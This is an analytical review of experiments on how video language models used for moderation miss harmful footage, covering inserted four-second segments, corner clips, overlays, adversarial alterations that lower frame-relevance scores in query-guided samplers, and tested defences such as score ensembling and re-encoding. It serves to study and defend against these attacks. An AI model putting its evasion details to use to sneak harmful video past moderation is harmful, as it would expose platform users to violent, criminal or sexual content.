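Cao and colleagues drew 200 harmless videos at random from LLaVA-Video-178K, a training dataset for video language models. They collected ten clips of each kind of harm and paired every harmless video with a random clip of each kind. In the main test, the harmful footage replaced four seconds of the video at a random point and filled the whole picture. In two other tests, the footage ran for the entire video. One placed it in the bottom right corner at a fifth of the picture's width and height, and the other laid it over the whole picture at 50% opacity.

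The researchers then asked each model a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this video contain violence?" They tested five open models: LLaVA-Video-7B, the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video. Larger models didn't fit on their two graphics cards.

The paper measures the share of videos for which a model answered "no". It calls this the harmfulness omission rate, but the rate counts every miss, including those where the model read the harmful frames, so "miss rate" is a more neutral name. The table gives the average over the five models.

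| Where the harmful footage appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture, four seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Corner, whole video | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Half-transparent overlay, whole video | 93% | 82% | 93% |

No sampler can skip footage that appears in every frame, so the failures in the last two rows must arise after sampling. Cao and colleagues attribute the failures with the corner clip, which covers 4% of the picture, to token compression. They attribute the overlay failures to the language model's relying too much on text and too little on the picture. Raising the overlay's opacity from 30% to 70% lowered the miss rate only slightly for LLaVA-Video-7B and the 32-billion-parameter model, and left it about the same for the other three.

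The averages don't show how much the models differed. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT-Video missed every inserted segment and every overlay, but recognised pornography placed in the corner in 59% of videos. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video answered "no" at least 84% of the time for every kind of harm in every position.

### How many segments went unread

Cao and colleagues attribute the models' failure to detect the inserted segment mainly to sparse sampling. But 16 frames sampled from a two-minute video would skip a randomly placed 4-second segment only about half the time. Sparse sampling alone could produce a miss rate near 100% only if the model read far fewer frames or the videos were much longer.

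The videos weren't much longer. Videos in the LLaVA-Video collection last between 5 and 180 seconds, according to *Supervising Recurrent Vision Transformers from Bottlenecked Context* (2026), which also uses the collection. The nine edited videos that Cao and colleagues describe individually last between 94 and 159 seconds.

The number of frames is less certain, because the paper lists the usual settings for each model but not the ones the researchers used. It gives 8 or 16 frames for VideoLLaMA2, 16 for ShareGPT4Video, 4 to 64 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and one frame per second for LLaVA-Video. The developers' page for LLaVA-Video, lmms-lab's *LLaVA Video 7B Qwen2*, sets a maximum of 64 frames, and its sample code spreads 64 frames evenly over the whole video. Hugging Face's *LLaVA-NeXT-Video Model Card* gives 32 frames per clip. That model's developers, LLaVA (2024), write that 16 frames fit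 its original input limit and that an extended limit allows up to 56.

The table shows how often these settings would miss a randomly placed 4-second segment entirely, if the sampled frames are evenly spaced and include the video's first and last frames. The longest video in the collection is three minutes.

| Model | Frames read | Unread in a two-minute video | Unread in a three-minute video | Measured miss rate |
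|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 64 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 32 | 0% | 32% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 32 | 0% | 32% | 93% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 52% | 68% | 97% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 8 | 79% | 86% | 97% |

If LLaVA-Video-7B ran as its developers recommend, it sampled at least one frame of every segment, and two or three in a two-minute video, yet it still missed 95% of the segments. Only a four-frame setting would skip the segment about as often as the models missed it, in 93% of two-minute videos and 95% of three-minute ones. Of the five models, only the LLaVA-NeXT-Video pair has such a setting.

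ShareGPT4Video isn't in the table because it doesn't space its frames evenly. It drops frames that resemble ones it has already kept, which should make it more likely to keep inserted footage. Cao and colleagues conclude from its 98% miss rate that the cause is how few frames the model reads, not how it chooses them. Their follow-up paper, *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025), gives reason to doubt this. It counts how many harmful frames different samplers pick when each reads 32 frames. At one frame per second, a 4-second segment contains four such frames. Over 48 videos, uniform sampling picked 0.92 of them on average and ShareGPT4Video's method picked about 1.5, so the model had probably read part of the segment in many of the videos where it answered "no".

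The follow-up also tested uniform sampling with 32 frames, and Qwen3-VL-8B missed 87.5% of the inserted segments, whichever small changes the researchers made to the segment's pixels. In videos of at most three minutes, no more than about 32% of segments can go unread at this setting, so in more than half of the videos the model read at least one harmful frame and still failed to report it. The test used only about two dozen videos per condition, but the resulting standard error of about seven points is far too small to explain the difference between 87.5% and 32%.

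Most of these failures are therefore suppression in the strict sense. The sampler still contributes, because usually only one of the 32 frames it selects is harmful.

### Whether the models can recognise the footage

A model could also have a high miss rate because it doesn't recognise the footage at all, or because it answers "no" to almost everything. Showing each model the harmful clips alone would test for this. Cao and colleagues don't report that test for the five models, but they ran a similar one on LLaVA-Video-7B. They took 50 harmless videos and enlarged the corner clip in steps until it covered the whole picture and the model saw nothing else.

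Once the clip reached half the picture's width and height, a quarter of its area, LLaVA-Video-7B missed fewer than 20% of the videos in all three categories. For pornography the miss rate fell to zero. For crime it went up and down as the clip grew from 60% to 100% of full size, so the model didn't always answer "yes" even when the footage filled every frame. These results suggest that it can usually recognise this kind of material. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video barely responded to clips at up to 30% of full width and height, the largest size in their tests.

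The follow-up paper shows that these two models can also recognise such footage. Cao and colleagues replaced each model's sampler with the query-guided sampler FRAG. Given a description of the harmful event, FRAG picked nearly all of the four harmful frames. For the same three kinds of harm, LLaVA-Video-7B then missed 14% of the inserted segments, VideoLLaMA2 20% and ShareGPT4Video 27%. In the original experiment, all three had missed at least 95%.

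The models usually report the footage when about four of 32 frames show it, but seldom when only one does. This may require several harmful frames, however many harmless ones surround them, or it may require harmful frames to make up a large enough share of the input. FRAG raises both the number of harmful frames and their share, from about 3% of the frames to about 12%.

Reading one frame per second would help a great deal if the number of harmful frames is decisive, but hardly at all if their share of the input is. Four seconds are 3.3% of a two-minute video, and reading more frames at a uniform rate leaves that share about the same. Cao and colleagues state that the share is decisive, but they didn't vary it separately from the number. A direct test would keep four harmful frames and change only the number of harmless ones.

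There is also evidence that the information reaches the model's first stage, the image encoder. In their original paper, Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its encoder, SigLIP, on 100 harmless videos and 100 harmful ones of each kind. They used a classifier on the encoder's features, then asked the complete model about the same input. Both recognised harmless videos well, but the complete model recognised far fewer of the harmful ones than the classifier did.

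If the features are enough to identify the harmful footage, the input must have included some of the harmful frames. It is harder to judge how much information the language model loses, because someone who classifies the features directly can set the boundary between harmful and harmless for this task, while the complete model has to answer an ordinary question in words.

A model can answer "yes" without having found the harmful footage. For some videos in which a model had answered correctly, Cao and colleagues asked it when the harmful event happened, where in the picture it was and what it showed. The times were wrong in all nine examples they give. In one video less than two minutes long, a theft occurred at 0:51, but the model placed it at 59:00 and described a woman with long blonde hair talking to someone in a hospital. They report that in most cases the description matched a harmless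 part of the original video.

The models seemed to do best on crime when the footage lasted only four seconds. This may be because ordinary videos contain police officers, arguments and people running, any of which could prompt a mistaken "yes". If so, the true miss rate for crime is higher than 91%.

### Cleaning the frames that the model has read

Many existing defences try to remove an attacker's changes from an image before a model reads it. In the September 2026 paper that separates omission from suppression, Zhu and colleagues tested whether such defences help when the problem lies in sampling or compression. They write the defence as a function d that processes the selected frames, which makes the model's answer

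y = f(d(V_S), q).

If the sampler reads none of the frames that an editor replaced, V_S is the same for the edited video and the harmless original, and so is d(V_S). A defence that uses only V_S and makes the model report harm in the edited video would also make it report harm in the original. An effective defence has to read other frames or use information that the sampled frames don't contain, such as the soundtrack.

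A defence could in principle help when the model reads frames that contain harmful footage. The researchers therefore tested both omission, where the harmful footage is missing from those frames, and suppression, where it is present. For omission, they used the 4-second segment and two methods that lower the relevance scores of harmful frames in query-guided samplers. For suppression, they used the corner clip and the overlay. They tested these five attacks with five open models, eleven defences and three kinds of harmful footage, giving 825 combinations with 100 videos each. Every model read 32 frames. Four of the five models were the same as or closely related to those in the earlier experiment, and VideoLLaMA3 replaced VideoLLaMA2.

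The trial included only videos that the model had missed without a defence, so the baseline detection rate was zero in every combination. With a defence, the models detected an average of 4.9% of the videos under omission and 3.0% under suppression.

Detection under omission is above zero partly because the sampling didn't leave out all the harmful footage. Zhu and colleagues' definition of omission allows for a few harmful frames, and the harmful clip typically filled about one of the 32 sampled frames. The comparison of 4.9% with 3.0% is therefore between about one harmful frame and a faint or small harmful picture in all 32, so the model typically read some harmful footage in both cases.

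Some of the detections may not reflect recovered evidence. When a trial starts with videos that a model has missed, any change to the input can turn a borderline "no" into a "yes", and there are no earlier "yes" answers to lose. One of the eleven defences only resizes the frames and pads their edges at random, which adds no information about what they show. Across all its combinations, it recovered about 3% of the videos, compared with about 4% for the average defence. The trial included no harmless videos, so it can't show whether a defence helped the models detect harmful content or just made them more likely to answer "yes". The trial also counted refusals to answer as detections.

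A separate measurement suggests why the defences do so little. The researchers used SigLIP to measure how closely the frames matched descriptions of the harmful content before and after each defence. The change ranged from a gain of 1.3% to a loss of 21.1% under omission, and from a gain of 0.1% to a loss of 29.3% under suppression. The defences target unnatural patterns of pixels, but the inserted harmful footage consists of natural pictures, so cleaning either leaves it unchanged or blurs it.

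### A defence that relies on motion

Ten of the eleven defences treat each frame separately. The eleventh, VideoPure, was built for video and cleans all the frames together. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next, to keep the result consistent over time. Its average detection rate was 3.4%, slightly below the 4.2% average for the ten image defences. For crime and violence, which often involve movement, its rates were only 1.6% and 1.4%.

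An optical flow program matches each object's position between neighbouring frames, so those frames need to be nearly alike. If a model reads 32 frames from a two-minute video, the frames are almost four seconds apart. Someone crossing a room may be at the door in one frame and gone in the next, or the scene may have changed. The program still returns an estimate, but the estimate doesn't describe any real movement.

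This is a convincing reason for the method to work badly on sampled frames, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test VideoPure on consecutive frames for comparison. It might not have helped there either, because VideoPure removes calculated disturbances, and a 4-second segment of ordinary footage contains none. A program that used motion to find abrupt changes would be more useful, but it would have to run on the full video before sampling.

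### Which model, and which defence

Zhu and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation among the 825 detection rates each factor explains on average.

| Factor | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Model | 25.4% |
| Kind of harmful footage | 9.4% |
| Attack | 7.9% |
| Defence | 3.1% |
| Combinations of factors, and chance | 54.2% |

LLaVA-Video-32B detected 8.2% of the videos on average, and VideoLLaMA3 detected 7.9%. The other three models detected between 0.1% and 2.4%. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because VideoLLaMA3 has about seven billion parameters, like the weaker models.

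The choice of defence matters in some cases, although the researchers call it inconsequential. The 3.1% covers only average differences across all models, attacks and kinds of footage. More than half of the variation is in the last row, and a rough calculation suggests that chance accounts for only about eight percentage points of it. The rest comes from defences that help in some combinations and not in others. When pornography appeared in the corner of the picture, LLaVA-Video-32B detected between 5% and 42% of the videos, depending on the defence. The best result came from PAD, which looks for and removes image patches that don't belong to their surroundings.

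The ten highest detection rates in the trial were all for pornography. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because a single picture is often enough to identify pornography, while a still from a fight may look like play. Their explanation fits the results for the corner clips, but not the original results for the inserted segment, where the five models missed pornography every time.

### Removing token compression

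The researchers switched off token compression to find out where the models lose harmful footage that is in every frame. In the LLaVA models, they removed the step that merges each 2 × 2 block of tokens, and in VideoLLaMA3, they disabled two compression settings. They then repeated the corner and overlay tests with two of the defences, PAD and DiffPure (which cleans images with a diffusion model).

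ShareGPT4Video arranges all 32 frames in one large image, so each frame takes up only a thirty-second of the image, and a clip in the corner of a frame fills about 0.1% of it. For this model, the researchers instead increased the resolution at which it processes the image.

Average detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. The table gives the change for each model in percentage points.

| Model | Crime | Pornography | Violence |
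|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | +6.5 | +6.8 | +0.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-32B | +17.0 | +14.8 | +6.2 |
| ShareGPT4Video | +0.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | +4.8 | +28.0 | −4.0 |

This is good evidence that compression causes some of the failures, because the sampled frames stayed the same and only the later processing changed. But it isn't the main cause for most models. The models still missed 89% of the videos, and nearly two thirds of the total gain came from three of the fifteen combinations in the table. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in LLaVA-Video-7B and ShareGPT4Video the features contain no usable sign of the harm, so extra tokens can't help. For LLaVA-Video-7B, this is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison, in which its encoder's features identified harmful videos much better than the full model did.

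The experiment didn't include the 4-second segment. Compression within a frame should matter less there, since the harmful footage fills the whole picture and remains even when neighbouring tokens merge. Compression across frames is more likely to cause problems. *VideoLLaMA 2* (2024), the developers' paper on that model, describes a step that reduces the number of tokens across frames as well as within them, so a single harmful frame can share its tokens with the harmless frames beside it. Switching off only the compression across frames, for videos in which the model reads exactly one harmful frame, would show how much it contributes.

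### Denser sampling and newer models

Zhu and colleagues gave every model the same 32 frames to make the results comparable, but some of the models can read more. LLaVA-Video-7B accepts 64 frames, and *RevisitQA* (2026), a benchmark of short videos, allows VideoLLaMA3-7B up to 128. At that limit, VideoLLaMA3-7B could read a two-minute video at one frame per second, which would include four frames of a 4-second segment.

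Neither the original experiment nor the defence trial compares different numbers of uniform frames or tests random sampling times, so they don't show how many failures an operator could prevent just by reading frames more often. The defence trial also can't show how common failures are, because it began with videos that the models had already missed.

Newer open models have the same weakness when they receive only 32 frames. In their follow-up, Cao and colleagues inserted 4-second segments of six kinds of harmful footage into videos, then sampled the frames uniformly. Qwen3-VL-8B missed 97% of the segments, Molmo2-8B 96% and InternVL3.5-8B 93%. The segments contained small pixel changes designed to mislead query-guided samplers. Uniform sampling doesn't use the scores these changes affect, but the changes may still have made the footage somewhat harder to recognise. The researchers also replaced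 the models' own samplers, and Qwen3-VL's sampler normally takes far more than 32 frames.

With the settings in *VideoNet*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 would each receive about four frames of a 4-second segment in a two-minute video, and Qwen3-VL would receive about eight, so frame sampling could not skip the segment entirely for any of them. These experiments include no proprietary models, so they don't show whether the three models would report the segment.

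The closest evidence on frontier models is about a different kind of harm. In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated short videos whose scenes are harmless on their own but convey something harmful together, such as a racist comparison. In a check with 20 participants, people judged 96% of the harmful videos to be harmful when they watched them in full, but only 2.5% when they saw the scenes separately and out of order. The table gives the share of harmful videos that three models detected.

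| Model | Without a list of harm categories | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% |

The models wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless videos. Adding the list of categories to the instruction more than doubled Gemini's detection rate. A longer instruction doesn't normally change which frames a uniform sampler picks, so most of that gain must come from how the model interpreted frames it was already receiving. Further training on such videos raised the detection rates of the best open models by more than 60 percentage points. Better instructions and training may therefore partly correct suppression, but they can't supply frames that the sampler left out.

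An inserted segment should be easier to recognise than an implied insult because each of its frames is harmful in itself, so the low rates in the table can't be carried over to inserted footage. But they show that a frontier model can read a whole short video and still miss what nearly every viewer understands.

Reading every frame wouldn't solve that problem if a system judged each frame separately. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), a study of safety filters for AI-generated video, proves that a filter which scores frames one by one and takes the highest score gives the same result whatever order the frames are in. In its human evaluation, people blocked 70.6% of the clips that had passed the filters, but only 16.0% of the same clips with their frames shuffled. Dense sampling would catch a single unsafe frame that sparse sampling skips, but not harm that exists only in the sequence.

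## Experiments on samplers that choose frames by content

Query-guided samplers can give a model several frames of an inserted segment instead of one or none, because those frames score highly if the question describes them. With one such sampler, FRAG, six models missed an average of 16.7% of 4-second harmful segments, compared with roughly 90% under uniform sampling. This improvement depends on accurate scores, and the uploader controls the frames that the sampler scores.

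### How three samplers use relevance scores

*FRAG* (Huang, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) selects frames by relevance alone. It shows each of 256 evenly spaced candidate frames separately to a full-size vision-language model, asks whether the image contains enough information to answer the user's question, and uses the probability of a "yes" as the frame's score. The 32 highest-scoring frames go to the answering model in chronological order, and all 32 can come from the same few seconds. Accuracy rose as Huang and colleagues increased the number of candidates to 512, but fell at 1,024 because the top frames had begun to bunch together.

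Adaptive Keyframe Sampling (AKS) also tries to spread the frames over the video. The version in *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) takes one candidate frame per second and scores it with BLIP, a smaller model that matches images to text. If the average score of the top frames exceeds the average of all the candidates by more than a threshold, the sampler takes the top frames wherever they are. Otherwise it splits the video and the frame budget in half and repeats the comparison within each half, down to a set depth.

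The threshold strongly affects how many frames AKS takes from a short event. Suppose a video has 128 candidates, the frame budget is 32, and an inserted segment contains four neighbouring candidates that score 1 and the rest score 0. Over the whole video, the top 32 candidates average 0.125 and all 128 average 0.03, a difference of about 0.09. If the segment lies within one quarter of the video, the difference is 0.19 in the half that contains it and 0.375 in the quarter. With a threshold of 0.2, AKS stops splitting at that quarter and takes its top eight frames, including all four from the segment. If the threshold is 0.8, AKS keeps splitting until it takes one frame from each of 32 parts, so it takes only one or two from the segment.

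Differential Keyframe Selection (DKS), from *Scaling Video-Language Models to 10K Frames via Hierarchical Differential Distillation* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025), avoids choosing frames that look alike. It ranks the frames by their CLIP similarity to the question, then goes down the list and takes a frame only if it differs enough from every frame already taken. It therefore skips a second, nearly identical picture of a fight, however relevant that picture is. In the paper's own model, ViLaMP, each skipped frame still contributes one token, so the model doesn't lose it completely.

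### Accuracy on ordinary videos

The table gives the gain in accuracy over uniform sampling, in percentage points, with the same model and the same number of frames. LongVideoBench is a set of questions about videos that average eight minutes.

| Sampler and model | LongVideoBench | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|
| FRAG, range over five models | +2.0 to +4.0 | +0.9 to +3.7 |
| AKS, range over three models | +3.8 to +5.0 | +0.9 to +2.3 |
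| FRAG, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +3.4 | +1.9 |
| AKS, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +4.5 | +1.9 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, since both teams tested this model with 32 frames. AKS did at least as well as FRAG there, although its scorer is much smaller. On NExT-QA, whose videos average less than a minute, FRAG changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.2 points, presumably because 32 evenly spaced frames already cover such short videos well.

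The published gains for DKS come from testing ViLaMP as a whole, so they don't show how much the sampler contributed. On the long videos in Video-MME, which average 40 minutes, ViLaMP beat the previous best model by 3.5 points without subtitles and 1.6 points with them.

Choosing frames by relevance alone isn't always better than spacing them equally. Tang and colleagues tried several selection rules on LLaVA-Video-7B with 64 frames. Taking the frames with the highest relevance scores raised accuracy on LongVideoBench from 58.9% to 62.4% but lowered it on Video-MME from 64.4% to 63.7%. They explain that many LongVideoBench questions concern a single moment, while Video-MME questions often require evidence from several.

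AKS also performs best on the two benchmarks with different settings. With the same maximum depth, a threshold of 0.2 gave 62.7% on LongVideoBench and 64.1% on Video-MME, while a threshold of 0.8 gave 61.3% and 65.3%. The 0.8 threshold, which works better on Video-MME, is the one that gave an inserted segment only one or two frames in the example above. An operator who chooses settings by average accuracy could unknowingly weaken the sampler's ability to catch short events.

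The quality of the scorer matters too. When Huang and colleagues replaced FRAG's scorer with SigLIP, a simpler image-text matcher, accuracy averaged 66.8% over five benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for uniform sampling. On three of the five, SigLIP did worse than uniform sampling. Using a large vision-language model as the scorer raised the average to 69.2%.

How well query-guided sampling works also depends on the question. According to *KFS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for frame selection, existing methods often do worse than uniform sampling when the question has little to do with what the video shows. *DIvide, then Ground* (2025) recommends uniform sampling for questions about a whole video and query-guided sampling for questions about particular moments. A moderator usually asks about the whole video, but the answer may depend on a few seconds of it.

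### Finding an inserted segment

In their follow-up paper, Cao and colleagues tested the three samplers on inserted segments. They used 200 harmless videos and 60 harmful clips, ten each of violence, crime, pornography, terrorism, scams and suicide. As before, they replaced four seconds of a video with harmful footage. They ran six open models with each sampler, with a budget of 32 frames. The table shows how often the models failed to recognise the footage.

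| Sampler | Average miss rate | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|
| DKS | 42% | 32% to 55% |
| AKS | 30% | 21% to 39% |
| FRAG | 17% | 11% to 25% |

All six models had judged every original video harmless, so the lower miss rates probably don't come from a general tendency to answer "yes".

The figure of roughly 90% for uniform sampling comes from the team's earlier paper, which used partly different models and only three kinds of harm. Qwen3-VL-8B allows a closer comparison. In the follow-up, it missed 87.5% of segments with uniform sampling in a small test, but 38% with DKS, 34% with AKS and 19% with FRAG in the main test. The improvement is therefore too large to be due to the change in models.

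However, the samplers were tested under very favourable conditions. Cao and colleagues had LLaVA-Video-7B describe each harmful clip, then gave the sampler that description to search for. A moderator can't describe footage that nobody has found yet, and would have to ask a more general question, such as whether the video contains violence. According to the paper, a general question separates the harmful frames less sharply from the rest. A question about violence also may not help find a scam. To search for six kinds of harm separately, FRAG would have to run its full-size scorer 1,536 times per video, once per question for each of 256 candidate frames.

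DKS probably has the highest miss rate because the frames of a 4-second clip tend to look alike. After it selects one frame, it rejects others that would have confirmed what the first one showed.

The difference between AKS and FRAG is harder to explain. Cao and colleagues point out that AKS uses some of its frames to cover more of the video. But by their count, both samplers picked between 3.5 and 3.8 of the four harmful frames available in these tests on average, so the answering models received almost the same amount of harmful footage. The difference may come from the other 28 frames. FRAG picks the frames that best match the description, while AKS includes more unrelated scenes.

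### Why the frame counts differ

The figure of 3.5 to 3.8 frames comes from the main tests, in which the samplers chose from pools of 60 to 130 candidates. Cao and colleagues also ran paired tests, which compare different versions of the same video. In those tests the pool held about 136 candidates, and AKS picked only 1.69 of the four harmful frames. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower count to the larger pool, but pool size can't be the whole explanation. The largest pools in the main tests were almost as large, and a frame with one of the four highest scores is in the top 32 of any pool.

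The way AKS splits the video is a better explanation. Suppose it divided the video into 32 parts and took the highest-scoring frames from each, as it does with a high threshold. Each part would contain an average of 4.25 of the 136 candidates. A segment of four candidates would lie within one part 29% of the time and otherwise span two. The table compares the number of harmful frames this method would select with the number Cao and colleagues measured.

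| Frame budget | Frames from each part | Expected harmful frames | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 (half a frame, rounded down) | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 1 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 64 | 2 | 2.94 | 2.86 |
| 128 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The close match suggests that AKS was spreading its frames almost as strictly as it can, so the paired tests are weak evidence of how well it finds short events with a lower threshold. The counts for FRAG also call for caution, because FRAG would have eight or nine harmful frames available, not four, when choosing from 256 candidates in a two-minute video. Its frame counts and miss rates may also come from different scorers, according to the paper.

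The paired tests also showed that uniform sampling selected an average of 0.92 harmful frames per video, which gives a tighter estimate of how often it skipped the harmful segment entirely. A segment usually contained one sampled frame or none, so the model received a harmful frame in roughly nine out of ten videos. If the videos in the small test of Qwen3-VL-8B were similar, sampling can account for at most about eight percentage points of the model's 87.5% miss rate.

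Query guidance therefore seems to help mainly by adding harmful frames to the one that uniform sampling usually finds. The extra frames compensate for the models' failure to reliably report a single harmful frame, so a model without this weakness would gain much less from query guidance on videos of this length. On an hour-long video, 32 evenly spaced frames usually miss a 4-second segment, so finding the segment at all would matter more.

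### When an uploader targets the score

Uploaders can also alter footage so that it gets a very low relevance score and the sampler doesn't select its frames. In Cao and colleagues' tests, this raised the average miss rate to between 84% and 97% for every combination of sampler and model.

In the paired tests, uniform sampling picked the same number of harmful frames whether or not the footage was altered. A sampler that removes near-duplicates without using the question picked 1.44 in one condition and 1.52 in the other, a difference within the margin of error. The number picked by AKS, which ranks frames by the affected score, fell from 1.69 to 0.71. Cao and colleagues conclude that the failure is in how frames are selected, not in the model's ability to recognise them.

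The result for uniform sampling can't support that conclusion, because a uniform sampler keeps the same frames even if the alteration makes them unrecognisable. The result for the near-duplicate sampler is somewhat better evidence, because that sampler chooses frames by their content. A direct test would give a model the same four harmful frames with and without the alteration and compare its answers.

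A sampler is more vulnerable the more its choices depend on one score. In a test on 36 videos, alterations aimed at each sampler's own scorer removed 64% of the harmful frames that AKS would have kept, but only 13% of those that DKS would have kept. The version of DKS in this test chose some frames by score and spread the rest over the video. DKS still wasn't safe, because it selects few harmful frames even without the alterations. When AKS could keep 128 of about 136 candidates, the alteration lowered its count of harmful frames only from 4.00 to 3.25, because it kept nearly every candidate anyway.

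### Combining scorers and re-encoding

Cao and colleagues tried seven defences on LLaVA-Video-7B with DKS, applying them before sampling, whereas Zhu and colleagues cleaned frames that the sampler had already selected. The most effective defence combined the relevance scores of several small models and lowered the average miss rate from 93.2% to 77.5%. The same model and sampler missed about 55% with unaltered footage, so combining scores reversed roughly two fifths of the increase that the alteration had caused.

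This works because an alteration that distorts one model's score may barely change another's. Suppose a frame's score falls from 0.99 to zero with one model but stays at 0.99 with a second. The average is still about 0.5, which may be enough to keep the frame among the top 32. Ranking by the higher of the two scores would protect the frame better, but would also admit every frame that either model overrates.

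The other six defences lowered the miss rate by between 2.0 and 8.7 points. One of them, which ran an extra detector for harmful content on the sampled frames, lowered it by 8.0 points.

Re-encoding had a larger effect in a separate test with AKS. Compressing the altered videos again at their original size lowered the miss rate from 94% to between 77% and 83%. Shrinking them to 360p (360 pixels high) lowered it to 46%. Many platforms re-encode uploads, so the files that reach a moderation system may have lost part of the alteration. The test doesn't show how much shrinking would reduce accuracy on ordinary videos, where small text or distant objects can matter.

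Cao and colleagues' frame counts cast doubt on their claim that most of the ranking remains distorted even at 360p. AKS selected an average of 1.85 harmful frames after shrinking, slightly more than the 1.69 it selected from unaltered footage in the paired tests. If the videos were comparable, shrinking fully restored the selection, and the remaining misses had other causes.

The counts also give some reason to doubt that the alteration affects only selection. Re-compression raised the number of harmful frames from 0.72 to as many as 1.52, and the miss rate fell by 17 points. Shrinking added only another third of a frame, but the miss rate fell by a further 31 points. The alteration may also have made the frames harder for the answering model to recognise, and shrinking may have undone that too.

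These gains could be smaller against an uploader who expects the defence. Combining scores helps only while some of the scorers are unaffected, and an uploader can target several at once. An uploader who knows how a platform re-encodes its videos can also prepare footage that survives the process. Cao and colleagues tested neither possibility and describe their results for combined scores as an upper limit on the protection. Among other measures, they recommend checking a random sample of the frames that the sampler discards.

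Asking the models to check again made little difference. One test prompted three of the models to check for harmful content, then describe the video, then check again with some guidance. Miss rates mostly stayed about the same or rose, because the models still had only the frames the sampler had selected.

### Models that choose where to look

In Gemini's agentic mode, by contrast, the model can load new footage when it looks again. Google claims in its developer guide that this mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves quality by about 7%. It advises developers to start with agentic mode, especially for better answers or lower token use. The 88% matches the long-video test that PPC Land reported, but accuracy in that test rose by only one percentage point, so the 7% must come from a different test or measure of quality.

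These vendor figures measure cost and accuracy on ordinary videos, so they provide no evidence about tampering. Cao and colleagues' experiments don't provide it either, because they left out proprietary models on the grounds that published descriptions mentioned only uniform sampling. Gemini's agentic mode isn't limited to uniform sampling. The experiments also left out open systems that search in several rounds, such as VideoAgent. Its language model reads a few evenly spaced frames, picks a stretch to explore and retrieves frames from it by relevance. The retrieval step depends on a score, so it may have the same weakness as AKS or FRAG. Google doesn't say whether Gemini uses a separate scorer.

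Choosing frames by content could give the model more or fewer frames of an inserted segment. If the model flags a scene as suspicious, it can load the scene at a higher frame rate and get far more than four frames of it. But if the editor keeps the original sound over the inserted footage, nothing in the transcript would lead the model to load those seconds.

Developers have limited ways to check what the model watched. According to the guide, a response lists each request for a segment or transcript, which confirms that the model used agentic mode. In Google's example, however, these entries contain an identifier and a signature but no start or end time. Custom frame rates work only in static mode, so developers can't require agentic mode to read at least one frame per second.

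A useful experiment would insert the same 4-second segment into a set of long videos, keep the original sound, and ask one Gemini model the same question in both modes. In static mode, the model receives about four frames of the segment, so any failure to report it would be suppression. If the model missed the segment more often in agentic mode, the researchers would need to know which seconds it had loaded to tell whether it had failed to report the segment or never received it.

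## What robustness to frame selection would require

Reading more frames reduces omission, but it doesn't eliminate suppression or limit the influence of planted frames. An operator therefore has to test several properties separately. Zhu and colleagues call for samplers that guarantee coverage, compression that keeps small or faint details, a better balance between pictures and text, and a check that detects when the system has probably discarded something important. These all concern hidden footage. Two further properties are needed to deal with planted frames and with answers that change with the sampling grid.

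### Four properties to test

Robustness to frame selection would require four properties. Coverage means that the system reads at least one frame of every event that lasts at least a stated time, with certainty or with a stated probability. Stability means that the output stays the same when the system samples different frames from the same video. Preservation means that an event affects the output once the system has read a frame of it. A bounded effect of planted frames means that replacing up to a stated number of frames can't change the output.

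| Property | What to measure | A useless system that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How often the system reads a frame of an event at the worst position | One that reads every frame and ignores them all |
| Stability | How often the output changes on a new draw | One that always gives the same answer |
| Preservation | How often the system reports an event it has read | One that reports violence in every video |
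| Bounded effect | How many replaced frames the output can withstand | One that always gives the same answer |

Average accuracy can hide instability. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), an image classifier was right on 87% of frames from 25 fps videos, but counting only the worst result among similar neighbouring frames lowered its accuracy to 73%.

Without coverage, a system can be stable only by ignoring what it reads. Suppose it reads a 4-second segment with probability 53%, as in the example of 16 frames from two minutes, and reports the segment if and only if it reads it. Two independent draws then give different answers about half the time (2 × 0.533 × 0.467). Without reading more frames, this system can be made stable only by having it miss the segment every time.

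### Short events and planted frames

Preserving brief real events conflicts with limiting the influence of planted frames. Averaging the frame scores hides a single violent frame even if it comes from a real fight, while taking the maximum lets one planted frame determine the result.

Taking the maximum score across frames also raises many false alarms. Even if the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless frames, with independent errors, it will flag 45% of harmless videos that have 600 frames. To flag only 1% of those videos, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless frame in 60,000.

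No way of combining the scores can remove the conflict entirely. Suppose an editor can replace five frames in either a harmless video or a copy in which ten frames show violence. The editor can make the two files identical by copying five of the violent frames into the harmless video and restoring the other five to their original content in the violent copy. Any single answer the system gives for the resulting file is wrong for one of the two originals. More generally, a system can guarantee correct answers despite ρ replaced frames only for events longer than 2ρ frames.

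This limit is high for a system that reads every frame. A 4-second event at 25 fps has 100 frames, so in principle the system could withstand 49 replacements. But if the system samples one frame per second, it reads only four frames of the event, and an editor who knows which ones can make the case ambiguous by replacing two.

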